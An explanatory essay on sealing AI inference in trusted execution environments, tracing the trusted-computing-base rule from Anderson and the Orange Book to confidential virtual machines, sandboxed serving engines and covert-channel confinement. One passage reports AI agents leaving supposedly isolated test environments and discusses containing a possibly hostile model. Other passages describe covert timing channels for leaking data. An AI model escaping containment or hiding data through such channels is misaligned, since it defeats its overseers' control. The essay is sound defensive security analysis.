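# Sealed AI workloads and the audit problem: can a small trusted computing base be checked completely?

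## What a sealed AI workload is

A sealed AI workload is a computation, usually the running of a trained model, on a machine whose operator can neither read its data nor change its code without being detected. The operator may be a cloud company, one of its administrators, or an intruder using an administrator's account. When a language model runs on an ordinary server, the user's question, the answer and the model itself are all readable in the host's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the hypervisor, the host's operating system, another tenant and someone with physical access as able to get at them there. Encrypting the disk and the network does not protect data in memory, because the processor normally needs unencrypted data to compute on. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting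 it, would solve this problem, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can slow a computation by a factor of up to 10,000.

Sealing relies on hardware and on software that works closely with it. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break the seal. "Trusted" here means only that people depend on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. Much of the TCB is privileged software, which has power over other programs on the same machine: the firmware that starts the machine, the hypervisor that divides it into virtual machines, the operating system's kernel, and the drivers. On an ordinary server, all of this software can access a user's data. Sealing removes that access from only some of it.

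### The hardware mechanisms

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the host's privileged software. The processor encrypts the region's memory with a key that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold. It also disables breakpoints, traces and counters inside the region, because an operator could otherwise use these debugging aids to watch a program from outside (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, *Confidential Inference Systems*, 2025).

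Some TEEs hold a single process. Others, called confidential virtual machines, hold a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Much of their appeal is that they can run ordinary Linux and ordinary AI software. Chrapek and colleagues ran the same language models under TDX and under SGX, Intel's process-sized TEE, and found TDX considerably easier to work with. But TDX requires the user to trust the entire guest operating system (the one inside the virtual machine) and its services, whereas SGX can run with only a minimal library. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes TEE protection as holding even when the underlying operating system is compromised. That is the design goal for the host's operating system, but an intruder in the guest's kernel is already inside the TEE.

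A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and initial data loaded into a TEE. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string, and in practice no one can find two different inputs that give the same string. A measurement therefore identifies a program exactly, but it gives no information about the program's quality, such as whether its kernel has a security hole.

Remote attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that gives a distant party the measurement of the software that is running. The signing key traces back to a secret in the chip, so the recipient can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and then compare the measurement with the expected one. A server with a GPU needs one statement from the processor about the virtual machine and another from the GPU about itself. Attestation fails if the signing key leaks, and Pattern Labs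 and Anthropic say a service provider must guarantee the key's safety. The recipient also needs to know what the statement covers, because an attestation may authenticate the virtual machine, the virtual firmware that launches it, or both, according to Google Cloud's documentation.

### A private question, step by step

Suppose someone types a question about a biopsy result into a phone. The model that can answer it is too large for the phone, so it runs in a data centre, on a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. In 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced a service with this layout that runs on machines in Google's cloud.

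Some of the work happens before the user sends a question. The host's hypervisor launches a confidential virtual machine, and the hardware records the machine's measurement. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are stored encrypted. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the virtual machine sends its attestation to a key server, which checks it and returns the decryption key in a form that only this virtual machine can open.

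**Network entry.** The phone also asks for an attestation. If the signature is valid and the phone accepts the measurement, it takes a public key from the statement and encrypts the question so that only the virtual machine can decrypt it. The message then travels through a relay. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a design in which a third party runs this relay and hides the phone's network address, while an anonymous token replaces the user's account, so even an insider who had broken every other defence would struggle to pick out one person's traffic. At the data centre, a load balancer chooses a server.

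The privileged software at this step is the operating systems and management tools of the relay and the load balancer. They handle only ciphertext, as long as the encryption does not end at either one. Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* warns developers that decrypting at the load balancer and passing on the plaintext breaks the end-to-end promise and brings the load balancer into the TCB.

**The confidential virtual machine.** The ciphertext reaches the host, where the privileged software is the boot firmware, the host kernel and the hypervisor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's GPU protections, assumes an attacker who controls all of this software and the peripheral devices. Such an attacker can still switch off the virtual machine, because the hardware protects secrecy and integrity but not availability. The study also excludes the most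 elaborate physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the wiring.

The protected side also has privileged software. Intel's TDX module, which runs in a special processor mode, manages the boundary between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. The virtual machine contains its own virtual firmware and guest kernel. Once a program in the virtual machine has decrypted the question, the guest kernel can read it, so a flaw in that kernel can expose the question. Attackers can also get in through requests from outside, so Apple confines the first parsing of network data to a separate process.

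**The serving engine.** A serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang splits the question into tokens, the word fragments the model processes, groups it with other users' questions, and runs the model to produce the answer token by token. It is part of the inference stack, the software that runs a trained model, along with the machine-learning libraries and the GPU's runtime and driver. The engine has no control over the guest kernel, which remains the privileged software at this step, but it sees every question unencrypted. A bug in the engine could send one user's text to another or write the biopsy question into a log. The TEE would not prevent this, because the hardware cannot distinguish proper from improper use of the data.

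The **GPU driver** is privileged software inside the guest kernel. The connection between processor and GPU runs through parts of the machine that the host controls, so the driver and the GPU first agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. The driver then puts encrypted data in a buffer outside the protected memory, and the GPU fetches it from there. Commands go through a separate encrypted channel. The traffic is heavy. In a synthetic model with 36 layers, Asad and Grunseid counted about 181 separate launches of GPU work for each decoding step, which adds one token to each answer. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine has in effect defeated the GPU's protection as well, because the virtual machine can fully configure the GPU.

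**The GPU.** The question is again unencrypted here, in the GPU's own memory. The privileged software is firmware on small control processors inside the device. On the H100, the model that Gu and colleagues studied, one control processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the main firmware before that firmware starts. The main firmware then sets up the GPU, manages its resources and receives the driver's commands. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver but not of the firmware. Gu and colleagues had to infer each control processor's role from intercepted messages and the wording of patents, and in some cases they could not determine it.

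The reply returns along the same route. The GPU encrypts its output, the driver decrypts it inside the virtual machine, the serving engine turns tokens into text, and a program encrypts the text for the phone. The host, load balancer and relay again carry ciphertext, and the privileged software is the same as on the way in. A copy remains on the server. Google promises to discard user data when the session ends, but whether it does depends on the software inside the seal.

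### Who wants the seal, and against whom

The person with the phone wants protection from the service. A security policy states exactly what must not happen and which attacker it guards against. For this person, the policy would be roughly "nobody except me and the model may read my question or my answer." "Nobody" includes both the cloud company and the company that made the model, which are different firms in many deployments. Chrapek and colleagues give the example of health records that a cloud model processes for an insurer and that a thief then uses to train another model. Outsiders could later extract names and medical histories from that second model.

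The model's owner worries that the host could copy the weights. Training can cost tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who copies the weights has the product. An owner who can seal them can rent machines from a cloud company, or install the model on a customer's premises, without exposing the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the two policies constrain each other. The program inside the TEE handles both the user's text and the owner's weights, so everyone involved must be able to audit its source code, and the owner cannot hide any secrets in it. They therefore recommend a generic program that loads whatever model it receives in encrypted form.

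The cloud company also benefits from such a seal, because it can tell both customers that it is unable to look. The slowdown is no longer much of an obstacle, according to two teams that measured it but did not test whether the seal holds. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a vendor of confidential computing, found a throughput loss of about 1 to 3 per cent on well-configured servers with NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, and 30 to 40 per cent on badly configured ones. Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, found a loss of 4 to 8 per cent on the older H100.

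Some operators need the opposite protection because they don't fully trust the workload and want to stop it from reaching outside its environment. In 2026, AI agents left test environments that were supposed to be isolated, as OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on an incident that July. A TEE alone does little to prevent this. It keeps the host out of the workload, and by hiding the workload's memory it may even make the workload harder to supervise. Containment depends on controlling the paths that lead out. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the sealed program has a single predefined channel to the host, so containment depends on how that channel is filtered.

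The change of purpose also changes which software has to be trusted. The user with the biopsy question can assume the hypervisor is hostile, because the processor blocks its access to the data. But an operator who relies on the hypervisor to block a model's network traffic needs it to work correctly. The same program can be outside the TCB for one policy and inside it for another.

### The origin of the term, and the auditor's problem

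In computer security, "sealing" first applied to stored data. Chromium's *SealedStorage* library still uses this older meaning. It encrypts data so that only a particular machine in a particular state can recover it. *Policy-Sealed Data* (Santos, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea to cloud services, to protect against administrators who mismanage customers' data by accident or on purpose.

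Abdullah, Freiling and colleagues (2019) extended sealing from data to computation in *Sealed Computation*, with what they believed was the first comprehensive formal definition. In their definition, one party provides a physical container and another seals a program inside it. After that, neither can reach the program's code or data except through a specified interface. The container can produce evidence, unique to that instance, of what it is running. Nothing about the program's internal state leaks beyond what the interface reveals. Any use that breaks the interface's rules ends the program and destroys the container. This last requirement suits a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box for secret keys, much better than a rack of cloud servers, so the AI services now called sealed are sealed in a weaker sense.

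In *Private AI Compute*, its announcement of a mass-market AI platform, Google promises phone users a "hardware-secured sealed cloud environment". The accompanying technical paper explicitly calls for a small TCB, so that people have to trust only the components essential to keeping their data confidential. Apple defines its TCB far more broadly, counting everything from the firmware through the host and guest operating systems to the application.

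Abdullah and colleagues saw that a seal of this kind merely moves trust from the cloud company to whoever makes the container. Their remedy is an auditor, who inspects the container and the program before the service starts and may add nothing to either. They show that the service then starts only in a correct state as long as this condition holds:

auditor honest ∨ (container maker honest ∧ software maker honest)

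The condition places no requirement on the cloud company. If either maker cheats, the condition requires the auditor to be honest, and the auditor will catch the fault. If the auditor cheats, both makers must be honest, so their products are correct from the start, and they watch to make sure the auditor secretly adds nothing.

The weak point in the proof is the assumption that an honest auditor "will catch the fault", because an honest auditor can still miss one. Abdullah and colleagues concede in their discussion that the size and complexity of software limit what anyone can verify, and that finished chips are hard to inspect. An old rule of computer security is that the trusted part should be small enough to check completely. The phone's question is handled by a Linux kernel, a GPU driver, a serving engine and firmware that NVIDIA does not publish. Who can check the software that does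 the sealing, and is it small enough for them to check all of it?

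## The rule that trusted software must be small enough to check in full

The rule comes from a problem the US Air Force had with shared computers in the early 1970s. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one machine at the same time, and many of them wrote their own programs. Any of these users might be working for an enemy and could write a program that attacked the operating system from inside. The Air Force asked a panel of specialists to plan research on the problem. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's main idea, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device.

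### The reference monitor

A reference monitor controls access using a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource they might use. Each cell lists the permitted uses, such as reading or writing a file. When a program tries to open a file, the monitor looks up the matching cell and allows or refuses the attempt.

Anderson required the mechanism to be tamperproof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". The second requirement also determines what counts as trusted. If the designers let a program skip the check, that program becomes part of the security mechanism, so it too must be tamperproof and small enough to check completely.

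Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed all three requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which was a simple kind of reference monitoring. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. Anderson argued that if the operating system itself counted as the reference monitor, the monitor came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, far too many to check completely. Testers had also broken into it several times, so it was not tamperproof either.

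The demand for completeness came from experience with such testers, known as tiger teams. Every tiger team the panel knew of had broken into its target. Repairing the flaws a team found did not make a system secure, because the team might have missed others. For the same reason, a team that found no flaws would not have shown that the system was secure. An attacker needs only one flaw, so checking most of the mechanism does not establish that the system is safe. Anderson concluded that there is no basis for certifying a system as secure unless someone can establish that the mechanism works correctly in all cases.

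The meaning of a complete check was less clear. The companion volume, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), equates the third requirement in one place with being provably correct, and in another with being small enough to test, exhaustively if necessary. Exhaustively testing a routine that takes two 32-bit numbers means trying 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take a computer running a billion tests per second more than 500 years. A proof can cover every input at once, but it requires a written statement of what the routine should do. In 1972 nobody could exhaustively test an operating system or prove one correct.

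The panel proposed taking most of the operating system out of the trusted part. Operating systems of the time had more than 100,000 instructions and nearly unrestricted access to memory, so a mistake almost anywhere could be fatal to security. Anderson explained that, on suitable hardware, each operating system service could run with only the access rights of the user it was serving. Only the code that records and grants those rights would then need a complete check.

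The reference monitor was a defence against users. Anderson assumed that guards and locks protected the machine, that the system knew who each user was, and that the hardware worked properly. The computer's operators were on the same side as the people whose secrets it held, whereas in a sealed workload the operator is the suspected attacker.

### Economy of mechanism

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave another reason for smallness in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The first of their eight design principles, economy of mechanism, is to keep a design as simple and small as possible. They thought this especially important for protection mechanisms because ordinary use does not reveal their faults. A flaw that lets one user read another's files, for example, goes unnoticed until someone tries to read them. Finding such flaws therefore requires reading the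 software line by line and examining the hardware, which works only if the design is small and simple.

But a small program is not always a simple one. In his memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer, one of the people who later turned the rule into a government standard, says the third requirement mistakenly assumes that it is. He recalls companies that limited the number of lines in each module. Their programmers complied by cutting a long module short and having it call another module that carried on from there. This made each module smaller but the whole program harder to follow.

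A small program can also inherit faults from the machine it runs on. In the early 1970s, Schaefer's employer, the System Development Corporation, joined IBM in testing VM/370, IBM's hypervisor. The hypervisor was small and well structured, and much of it followed a simple design, but the testers still gained full control fairly quickly. In many cases they did not need to find a coding mistake, because the hypervisor faithfully imitated the computer's hardware, including its security flaws.

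Speed also made it hard to keep the trusted part small. Every call into an isolated mechanism takes extra instructions, so designers were tempted to put more code inside the boundary. Other code, such as the scheduler, had to be inside even though it doesn't enforce any security rule. The scheduler decides whose program runs next, and it needs access to everyone's jobs to do this efficiently. A hostile program can then use the scheduler's decisions to signal secret information to a user without clearance. The serving engine that handles the biopsy question is in a similar position, because it needs access to all users' questions to group them.

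Researchers had called the minimal trusted core a security kernel. By the end of the 1970s, many of them preferred "trusted computing base", a looser term that could include schedulers and similar software. Schaefer believes this change amounted to abandoning the third requirement.

### The Orange Book

The Department of Defense (1985) made the rule part of a graded standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover. An earlier edition had appeared in 1983. A government centre evaluated commercial products against the standard, free of charge, and gave each one a class. The classes ran from D, for products that failed to qualify for anything higher, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, the highest.

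Grading relaxed the rule, because a product no longer had to satisfy it completely to be useful. The Department of Defense wanted trusted products to be widely available, so it defined the TCB to include mechanisms too large or complex to meet the third requirement. At the extreme, the TCB was the entire system, which was typical of products with security added to an existing design. Such products could still earn one of the lower classes based on tests, although the department acknowledged that no test of something so complex can be exhaustive. A confidential virtual machine that runs ordinary Linux is similar, because its whole guest kernel is inside the seal.

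The higher classes came closer to the original rule, now restated in terms of simplicity as well as size. Class A1 had three duties that bear on a complete check, all of which it inherited from lower classes:

- People who thoroughly understood the TCB had to analyse and test its design documents, source code and object code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces. This duty began at B1.
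- Developers had to put significant effort into minimising the TCB's complexity and excluding modules that were not critical to protection. This duty began at B3.
- The TCB had to resist attempts to break in, and the testers could find only a limited number of flaws. This pass mark also applied at B3.

A1 added a mathematical treatment of the design. The developer wrote a formal model of the security policy and proved it consistent with its axioms. The developer then wrote a formal specification of what the TCB does and showed that this specification agreed with the model, using formal methods where tools existed. Finally, the developer matched the elements of the specification to the elements of the TCB's code and hardware, and argued informally that they corresponded. An A1 system could therefore have a verified design and still contain programming errors.

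The A1 testing requirements allowed for such errors. A system could pass only if testers found no design flaws and "no more than a few correctable implementation flaws". The developer had to correct these, the team had to test again, and there had to be "reasonable confidence that few remain". So even A1 did not require a complete check, if that means one that leaves no flaw in the TCB that could break the stated policy.

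The guidelines for A1 testing show how much work supported this confidence. A team needed at least three people with degrees in computer science or the equivalent, two of whom had tested another system before. Besides running the developer's tests, they had to devise at least 25 of their own attempts to get around the system's security. The testing had to last at least three months, and each member had to spend at least 50 hours working on the machine, so a team of three spent at least 150 hours, not counting time reading code.

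A1 systems could also have known leaks called covert channels, which pass information against the policy by using something never meant to carry it. For example, one program might signal to another by varying how heavily it uses the disk. Closing every covert channel would have been very expensive, so the Department of Defense considered channels of less than one bit per second acceptable in most settings. At just under that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in less than five minutes. Whether such a leak counts as a flaw depends on the policy, so a check can be complete for one policy and incomplete for a stricter one.

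The Department of Defense put several harder tasks into a section called "Beyond Class (A1)", most of them out of reach for the technology of the time. The most ambitious was to verify the TCB down to its source code, which has since become possible for some small kernels. Evaluators would also consider whether the TCB's hardware and firmware worked correctly, and whether the compilers, assemblers and loaders did, because a faulty or malicious compiler can turn sound source code into an unsafe program. The first draft of the standard, in 1982, had included a class A2 for verified implementations, but the drafters could not name a candidate for it and removed it from the final version. Schaefer recalls that at least one government buyer demanded an A2 product anyway, so that the purchase would not become obsolete.

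### What became of A1

Few products reached A1. Schaefer, who joined the evaluation centre as chief scientist in 1982, names two that it evaluated at this level: SCOMP, made by Honeywell, and GEMSOS, part of a Gemini network processor. He doesn't say how many lines of code these systems had or what their makers spent on them. The Orange Book set no limit on size, so his account doesn't show how small a TCB had to be to pass.

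He gives much more detail about delay. The standard's wording was ambiguous, and the evaluators treated each decision about its meaning as a legal precedent. A decision could take from weeks to years. Decisions also tended to add requirements that products already under evaluation had to meet. Meanwhile, vendors had to guess which design would pass, and a wrong guess was very expensive to correct. Some vendors cancelled products because the hardware had become obsolete while they waited.

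A system also had to meet every requirement of a class to receive that rating. According to Schaefer, two hypervisors met A1's requirements for architecture and formal verification but would have received a D, because they could not track what each person did inside a virtual machine with several users. Even the lower C classes required control over individual users.

By the time a product passed its evaluation, the vendor was selling a version several maintenance releases newer than the one the team had examined. The centre created a programme for extending a rating to later versions without starting again. During Schaefer's time there, its staff never agreed on how to apply the programme to products at B2 or above, whose more thorough original checks were harder to keep up to date as the software changed.

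Demand did not make up for these costs. When the Air Force wanted to require a B2 operating system, a procurement officer refused, because only one product qualified and the requirement would have shut out competition. Users found trusted systems awkward and confusing. Schaefer could not persuade his own centre's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use a product from the centre's list.

Later schemes dropped the single scale of classes. Under the Common Criteria, the international successor, evaluators test a product against a "protection profile", a set of requirements for a particular kind of product and use. Schaefer says committees wrote the later criteria to harmonise different approaches to protection. He thinks the result is worse, because buyers cannot easily compare products that meet slightly different profiles. He is defending a standard he helped to write, though he is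 frank about its faults and his part in them.

He explains the lack of trusted products by saying that slow, unpredictable evaluations drove vendors away. If he is right, A1 failed mainly for commercial and administrative reasons. The standard never required a complete check, so the episode is poor evidence on whether people can check a small TCB completely. It better supports the claim that even a less demanding check can take longer than the product's commercial life.

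### The rule as an argument

Applied to a sealed workload, the rule amounts to an argument with five premises:

- **P1.** Someone can list every part that is able to break the security policy.
- **P2.** The list is small, by a measure that tracks how difficult the parts are to check.
- **P3.** People can check something that small until no relevant flaw remains.
- **P4.** What runs is what they checked.
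- **P5.** The hardware beneath it holds.

Therefore the seal holds.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows. If one is false, the seal may still hold, because a flaw does no harm until somebody finds and uses it. But the operator's customers then have no good reason to rely on the seal, which was Anderson's point about certification. The argument is also weaker than any one of its premises. If each premise independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 59 per cent.

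P1 comes first because nobody will check a part that is missing from the list of trusted parts. It follows from the second requirement on a reference monitor, which implies that any program the monitor does not check must be trusted. The list also depends on the security policy, since only some policies require trust in the hypervisor.

P2 is there only to make P3 believable. If people could check ten million lines of code as reliably as a thousand, the size of the TCB would not matter. P2 mentions a measure because line count, the obvious one, can mislead. The programmers who cut up their modules made each module shorter but the whole program harder to check.

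P3 is the boldest claim of the five. The 1972 panel demanded a complete check but left how to do it to future research, and the Orange Book required only confidence that few flaws remained. The word "relevant" makes the task somewhat easier. If the policy is about secrecy, for instance, the check must find any bug that copies one user's question into another user's answer, but it can ignore bugs that merely crash the service.

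P4 was easier to satisfy when the customer owned the computer. For A1, the Department of Defense required procedures to ensure that the software, firmware and hardware updates a customer received exactly matched the vendor's master copy. The person with the biopsy question never receives a copy, so the phone has to rely on remote attestation. Even if the running binary matches the approved one exactly, that does not prove that the binary corresponds to the source code the auditors read.

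P5 was largely an assumption in 1972. Anderson reported that hardware faults had caused few security problems on large shared systems, and the machines stood in guarded rooms. For a sealed workload, the hardware has to protect the workload's secrets from the company that owns the building, controls the power supply and can open the case.

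## Which parts must be trusted, and which can be moved out

P1 requires a list of every part that could break the security policy. For the service that answers the biopsy question, the user, the model's owner and an operator worried about the model's behaviour each have their own policy, so the TCB differs for each.

### Three policies for one server

One test settles whether a part belongs on the list: if an attacker had full control of it, could the attacker break the policy?

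The user's policy is that the operator never learns the text of the question or the answer. An attacker who controls the hypervisor, the host kernel, the relay or the load balancer sees only ciphertext, so these parts are outside the TCB. The guest kernel, the GPU driver, the serving engine and the GPU's firmware can all access the plaintext, so they are inside, together with the processor and Intel's TDX module. The program on the phone that checks the attestation is also inside, because if it accepted a false attestation, the phone would encrypt the question for the attacker. The model's weights are normally outside, because the model's output goes only to the user. But if the model can search the web, the weights are inside too, because tampered weights could make it put the biopsy result into a search query.

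The model owner's policy is that the host never obtains the weights. For this policy, the TCB includes the key server, which was irrelevant to the user's policy. It excludes the phone's attestation check, because a deceived phone exposes only the user's question. Some of the software in the virtual machine can also be moved out of the TCB. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out who is responsible for what when a model runs in a confidential virtual machine. The application developer writes the gateway, which handles prompts and logging but has no access to the model's keys or unencrypted weights. The user has to trust the gateway because a faulty one could write the biopsy question to a log, but the model's owner doesn't have to trust it as long as the guest kernel keeps it out of the serving engine's memory.

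A small change in the policy's wording can add to the list of parts that must be trusted. A customer who sends a model enough carefully chosen questions can use the answers to train a copy of it, an attack called model extraction. A policy that covers only the host does not cover this attack. If the owner extends the policy to customers, the code that limits how often each customer may use the model becomes part of the TCB. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), a design for protecting models on very small computers, puts such a limit in the trusted part for this reason.

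The third policy is that the workload sends nothing out except through one channel. The suspected attacker is now the software inside the seal, including a guest kernel that the model may have taken over. That software is no longer in the TCB, because the policy has to hold even if all of it is hostile. The TCB now includes the filter on the permitted channel, as well as the hypervisor and the host kernel, which provide the virtual machine's network and disk. Unlike the other two policies, this one doesn't depend on memory encryption, because an operator who can read the workload's memory is no threat to it.

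| Part | User's text stays secret from the operator | Weights stay secret from the host | Only one channel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and TDX module | in | in | in |
| Guest kernel and GPU driver | in | in | out |
| Serving engine | in | in | out |
| GPU firmware | in | in | out, if the host restricts which memory the GPU can reach |
| Gateway that handles prompts | in | out | out |
| Attestation check on the phone | in | out | out |
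| Key server | out | in | out |
| Hypervisor and host kernel | out | out | in |
| Filter on the permitted channel | out, if it sees only ciphertext | out, if it sees only ciphertext | in |

A service that makes all three promises depends on every row. Apple counts every component, so it has in effect chosen the longest list. If the filter in the last row sees only ciphertext, it can limit where messages go and how large they are, but it cannot tell a harmless message from a stolen one. If the operator lets the filter read the messages, the user has to trust the filter too.

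### What remains after the host is gone

Confidential computing is good at removing the host from the first two lists. According to NVIDIA, it stops a host administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory, an intruder from copying unencrypted weights off the disk, and anyone from attaching standard debugging tools to the workload. It does not protect against a malicious guest image from the model's provider, vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine, or an application that logs what its users send. It also does not stop a corrupt administrator of the attestation or key-release service, a physical attack, or a side channel, which leaks information through a measurable effect of a computation, such as how long it takes.

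The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology can shrink the TCB if used correctly, although it lacks security certifications. It does remove the hypervisor and host kernel from the TCB, but what remains can still be enormous. *Veil* (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023) points out that AMD officially supports only Linux inside its confidential virtual machines, and puts Linux at more than 31 million lines of code, with hundreds of vulnerabilities discovered every year. *Cabin* (Mei, Xia and colleagues, 2024) also describes the kernels in these machines as large and vulnerable.

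For the software left inside, NVIDIA relies mainly on the parties agreeing on signed software, expected measurements, permitted network paths, logging rules and the conditions for releasing keys. In practice, the parties do not need unrestricted access to one another's source code. NVIDIA adds that high-assurance deployments may still call for source review or an outside audit, especially where code handles customers' data, and the biopsy service is one such deployment.

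### The confinement problem

The host can be outside the user's TCB because it never needs the plaintext. The inference stack has to read the plaintext, so encryption cannot remove it from the TCB. The stack can be outside the TCB only if something else controls every channel through which it could pass on the user's question.

Butler Lampson described this in 1973 as the confinement problem. A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data and be sure the program does not pass the data to its author. Lampson identified three ways the program could leak the data. The obvious way is to save the data in a file or send its author a message. The program could also hide the data in its legitimate output, such as the bill for a service. The third way is a covert channel, such as varying how heavily the program loads the machine.

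Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Erebor*, analyze the problem for confidential virtual machines. They assume a service provider that returns correct answers but secretly collects its customers' data. They reason that customers can catch wrong answers by comparing several providers but cannot see a leak. The provider controls both the guest kernel and the service program, and may be colluding with the cloud company. The kernel could read the program's memory. The program could write the data to disk or send it over the network. If something blocks both routes, the program could hide the data in innocent-looking requests to the kernel, for example by asking for 65 bytes of memory to signal the letter A and 66 to signal B.

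Software can intercept such requests, but timing is harder to control. Suppose a serving engine streams its answer at 30 tokens per second and delays some tokens by a few milliseconds, so that a long gap means 1 and a short gap means 0. The host cannot read the encrypted packets, but it can time them. A question of 1,000 characters is 8,000 bits, so at one bit per token it would leak in about four and a half minutes of output. Network noise would slow the leak, but the rate without noise is 30 times the Orange Book's threshold of one bit per second.

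The remedy is to send equal amounts of data at fixed intervals, whether or not the engine has anything ready. Zhang and colleagues suggest this but treat timing attacks as out of scope for their system. The interval has to suit the slowest token, so the reader waits longer for the answer. Even then, the sandboxed program shares the processor's caches with the guest kernel, and a hostile kernel can observe which parts of a cache the program has used. Zhang and colleagues concede that an efficient and provable defence against this would require hardware changes.

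*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) avoids sharing a processor by putting the enforcement on a programmable network device that is physically separate from the machine running the untrusted software. The device encrypts everything the software sends and makes the traffic regular. Lee and colleagues report only a marginal slowdown on workloads that include fine-tuning a language model, batch inference and molecular simulation. None of these has a person waiting for each word of an answer, so the result is little evidence of how much regular traffic would slow a chat service. The device controls only the network, so an operator who owns the building can still measure how much electricity the server uses.

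The confinement problem is much harder for covert channels than for a program's direct outlets. Engineers can list the direct outlets because the processor and the kernel offer a limited set of ways to write memory, make requests and reach devices. They have no comparable way to list covert channels, since any shared resource could be one if somebody outside can measure its use. P1 is therefore plausible for a policy that tolerates slow leaks, but doubtful for one that tolerates none.

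Confinement protects only secrecy. A perfectly confined serving engine could still report a malignant biopsy to the user as benign. If the policy requires correct answers, the engine stays in the TCB however well it is confined.

### Splitting the program

The most direct way to move code out is to split a program and keep only the security-critical piece in the protected region. Kiri and colleagues did this on a development board with ARM's TrustZone-M, which divides a microcontroller into a Secure World and a Normal World. The Secure World holds sensitive items such as signing keys, while the Normal World runs everything else and may be under an attacker's control. Running all the inference code in the Secure World to protect a model took 34,865 lines, most of them from a neural-network library, and a bug in any of them could have exposed the keys as well.

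VECODI keeps the inference code in the Normal World's memory and adds a small guard program in the Secure World. The guard first checks the hash of the code and decrypts the private part of the weights into a memory region closed to other software. When a request arrives, the guard checks the customer's signature and the number of runs the customer has left. It then turns off interrupts so no other program can take over the processor, opens the region and starts the inference code. When the code finishes, the guard wipes its working memory and closes the region again.

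The guard has 1,523 lines of code, 4.4 per cent of the original figure, and does not grow when the owner changes the model or the neural-network library. It added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent, to an inference of about 1,161 milliseconds.

How much code this moved out of the TCB depends on the security policy. To protect the keys in the Secure World, one now has to trust only the 1,523 lines, because the inference code cannot reach the keys even if an attacker takes it over. Keeping the weights secret still requires trusting the inference code as well, so the TCB for that policy is about as large as it was before the split. The inference code works on the decrypted weights and can write to ordinary Normal World memory, where an attacker could read them. Kiri and colleagues assume that the model's owner has made sure this does not happen, but they admit that code of this size may contain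 mistakes.

The technique also depends on the device being simple. The microcontroller has one core, and the model occupies 76 kilobytes. On a server with dozens of cores, turning off interrupts on one core would not stop programs on the others from accessing the open memory.

### Sandboxing the inference code

Continuum, a system for private inference from Edgeless Systems, keeps the whole serving engine inside the confidential virtual machine but does not rely on it for secrecy. Engines such as vLLM come from outside developers who update them often, and Edgeless Systems considers it impractical to review each version and include it in the attestation. Continuum therefore runs the engine in a sandbox based on gVisor, which intercepts an application's requests to the operating system and handles most of them itself. The engine can communicate only with the GPU and with a proxy that encrypts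 any data that leaves. It cannot write plaintext to the disk, the network or unprotected memory.

This moves the part of the inference stack that changes most out of the user's TCB, so a new version of the engine does not require a new audit. gVisor, the proxy, the guest kernel and the GPU driver stay in the TCB. Each request that gVisor intercepts takes somewhat longer than a direct one. The GPU connection also leaves a large attack surface, because the engine must constantly send commands to a driver inside the guest kernel. A flaw in that driver could let hostile engine code take over the kernel and bypass the sandbox.

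A malicious engine can also leak data through other customers' replies, because it handles many people's questions together. Its author can open an account, send a trivial question and receive the biopsy question as the answer. The proxy's encryption would not prevent this, because it keeps outsiders from reading the reply but does not establish that the text belongs to the person who receives it. To prevent this leak, the sandbox has to separate customers from each other, which makes it harder to group their questions.

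A sandbox can also help when a company keeps its code secret because the code is valuable. Outsiders cannot audit such code, whatever its size. Google's Oak Functions runs it in a container that stops it from keeping logs, saving data, opening network connections or interacting with the host except in ways the sandbox explicitly allows. Users can check the open-source sandbox without needing to see the company's program.

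### Replacing the guest kernel, or taking away its power

Sandboxes of this kind leave a large kernel in the TCB. Project Oak, the open-source project behind Oak Functions, wrote the Oak Restricted Kernel to make it feasible to review all the source code running in a TEE. It replaces a general-purpose operating system and has its own first-stage boot code and tightly controlled channels to the host. The kernel and the application running on it remain in the TCB, but Project Oak classes their developers as "trusted-but-transparent", meaning that they could break the policy but anyone can read their code. Only the TEE's maker is trusted without this condition. The project leaves side channels to TEE makers and other researchers.

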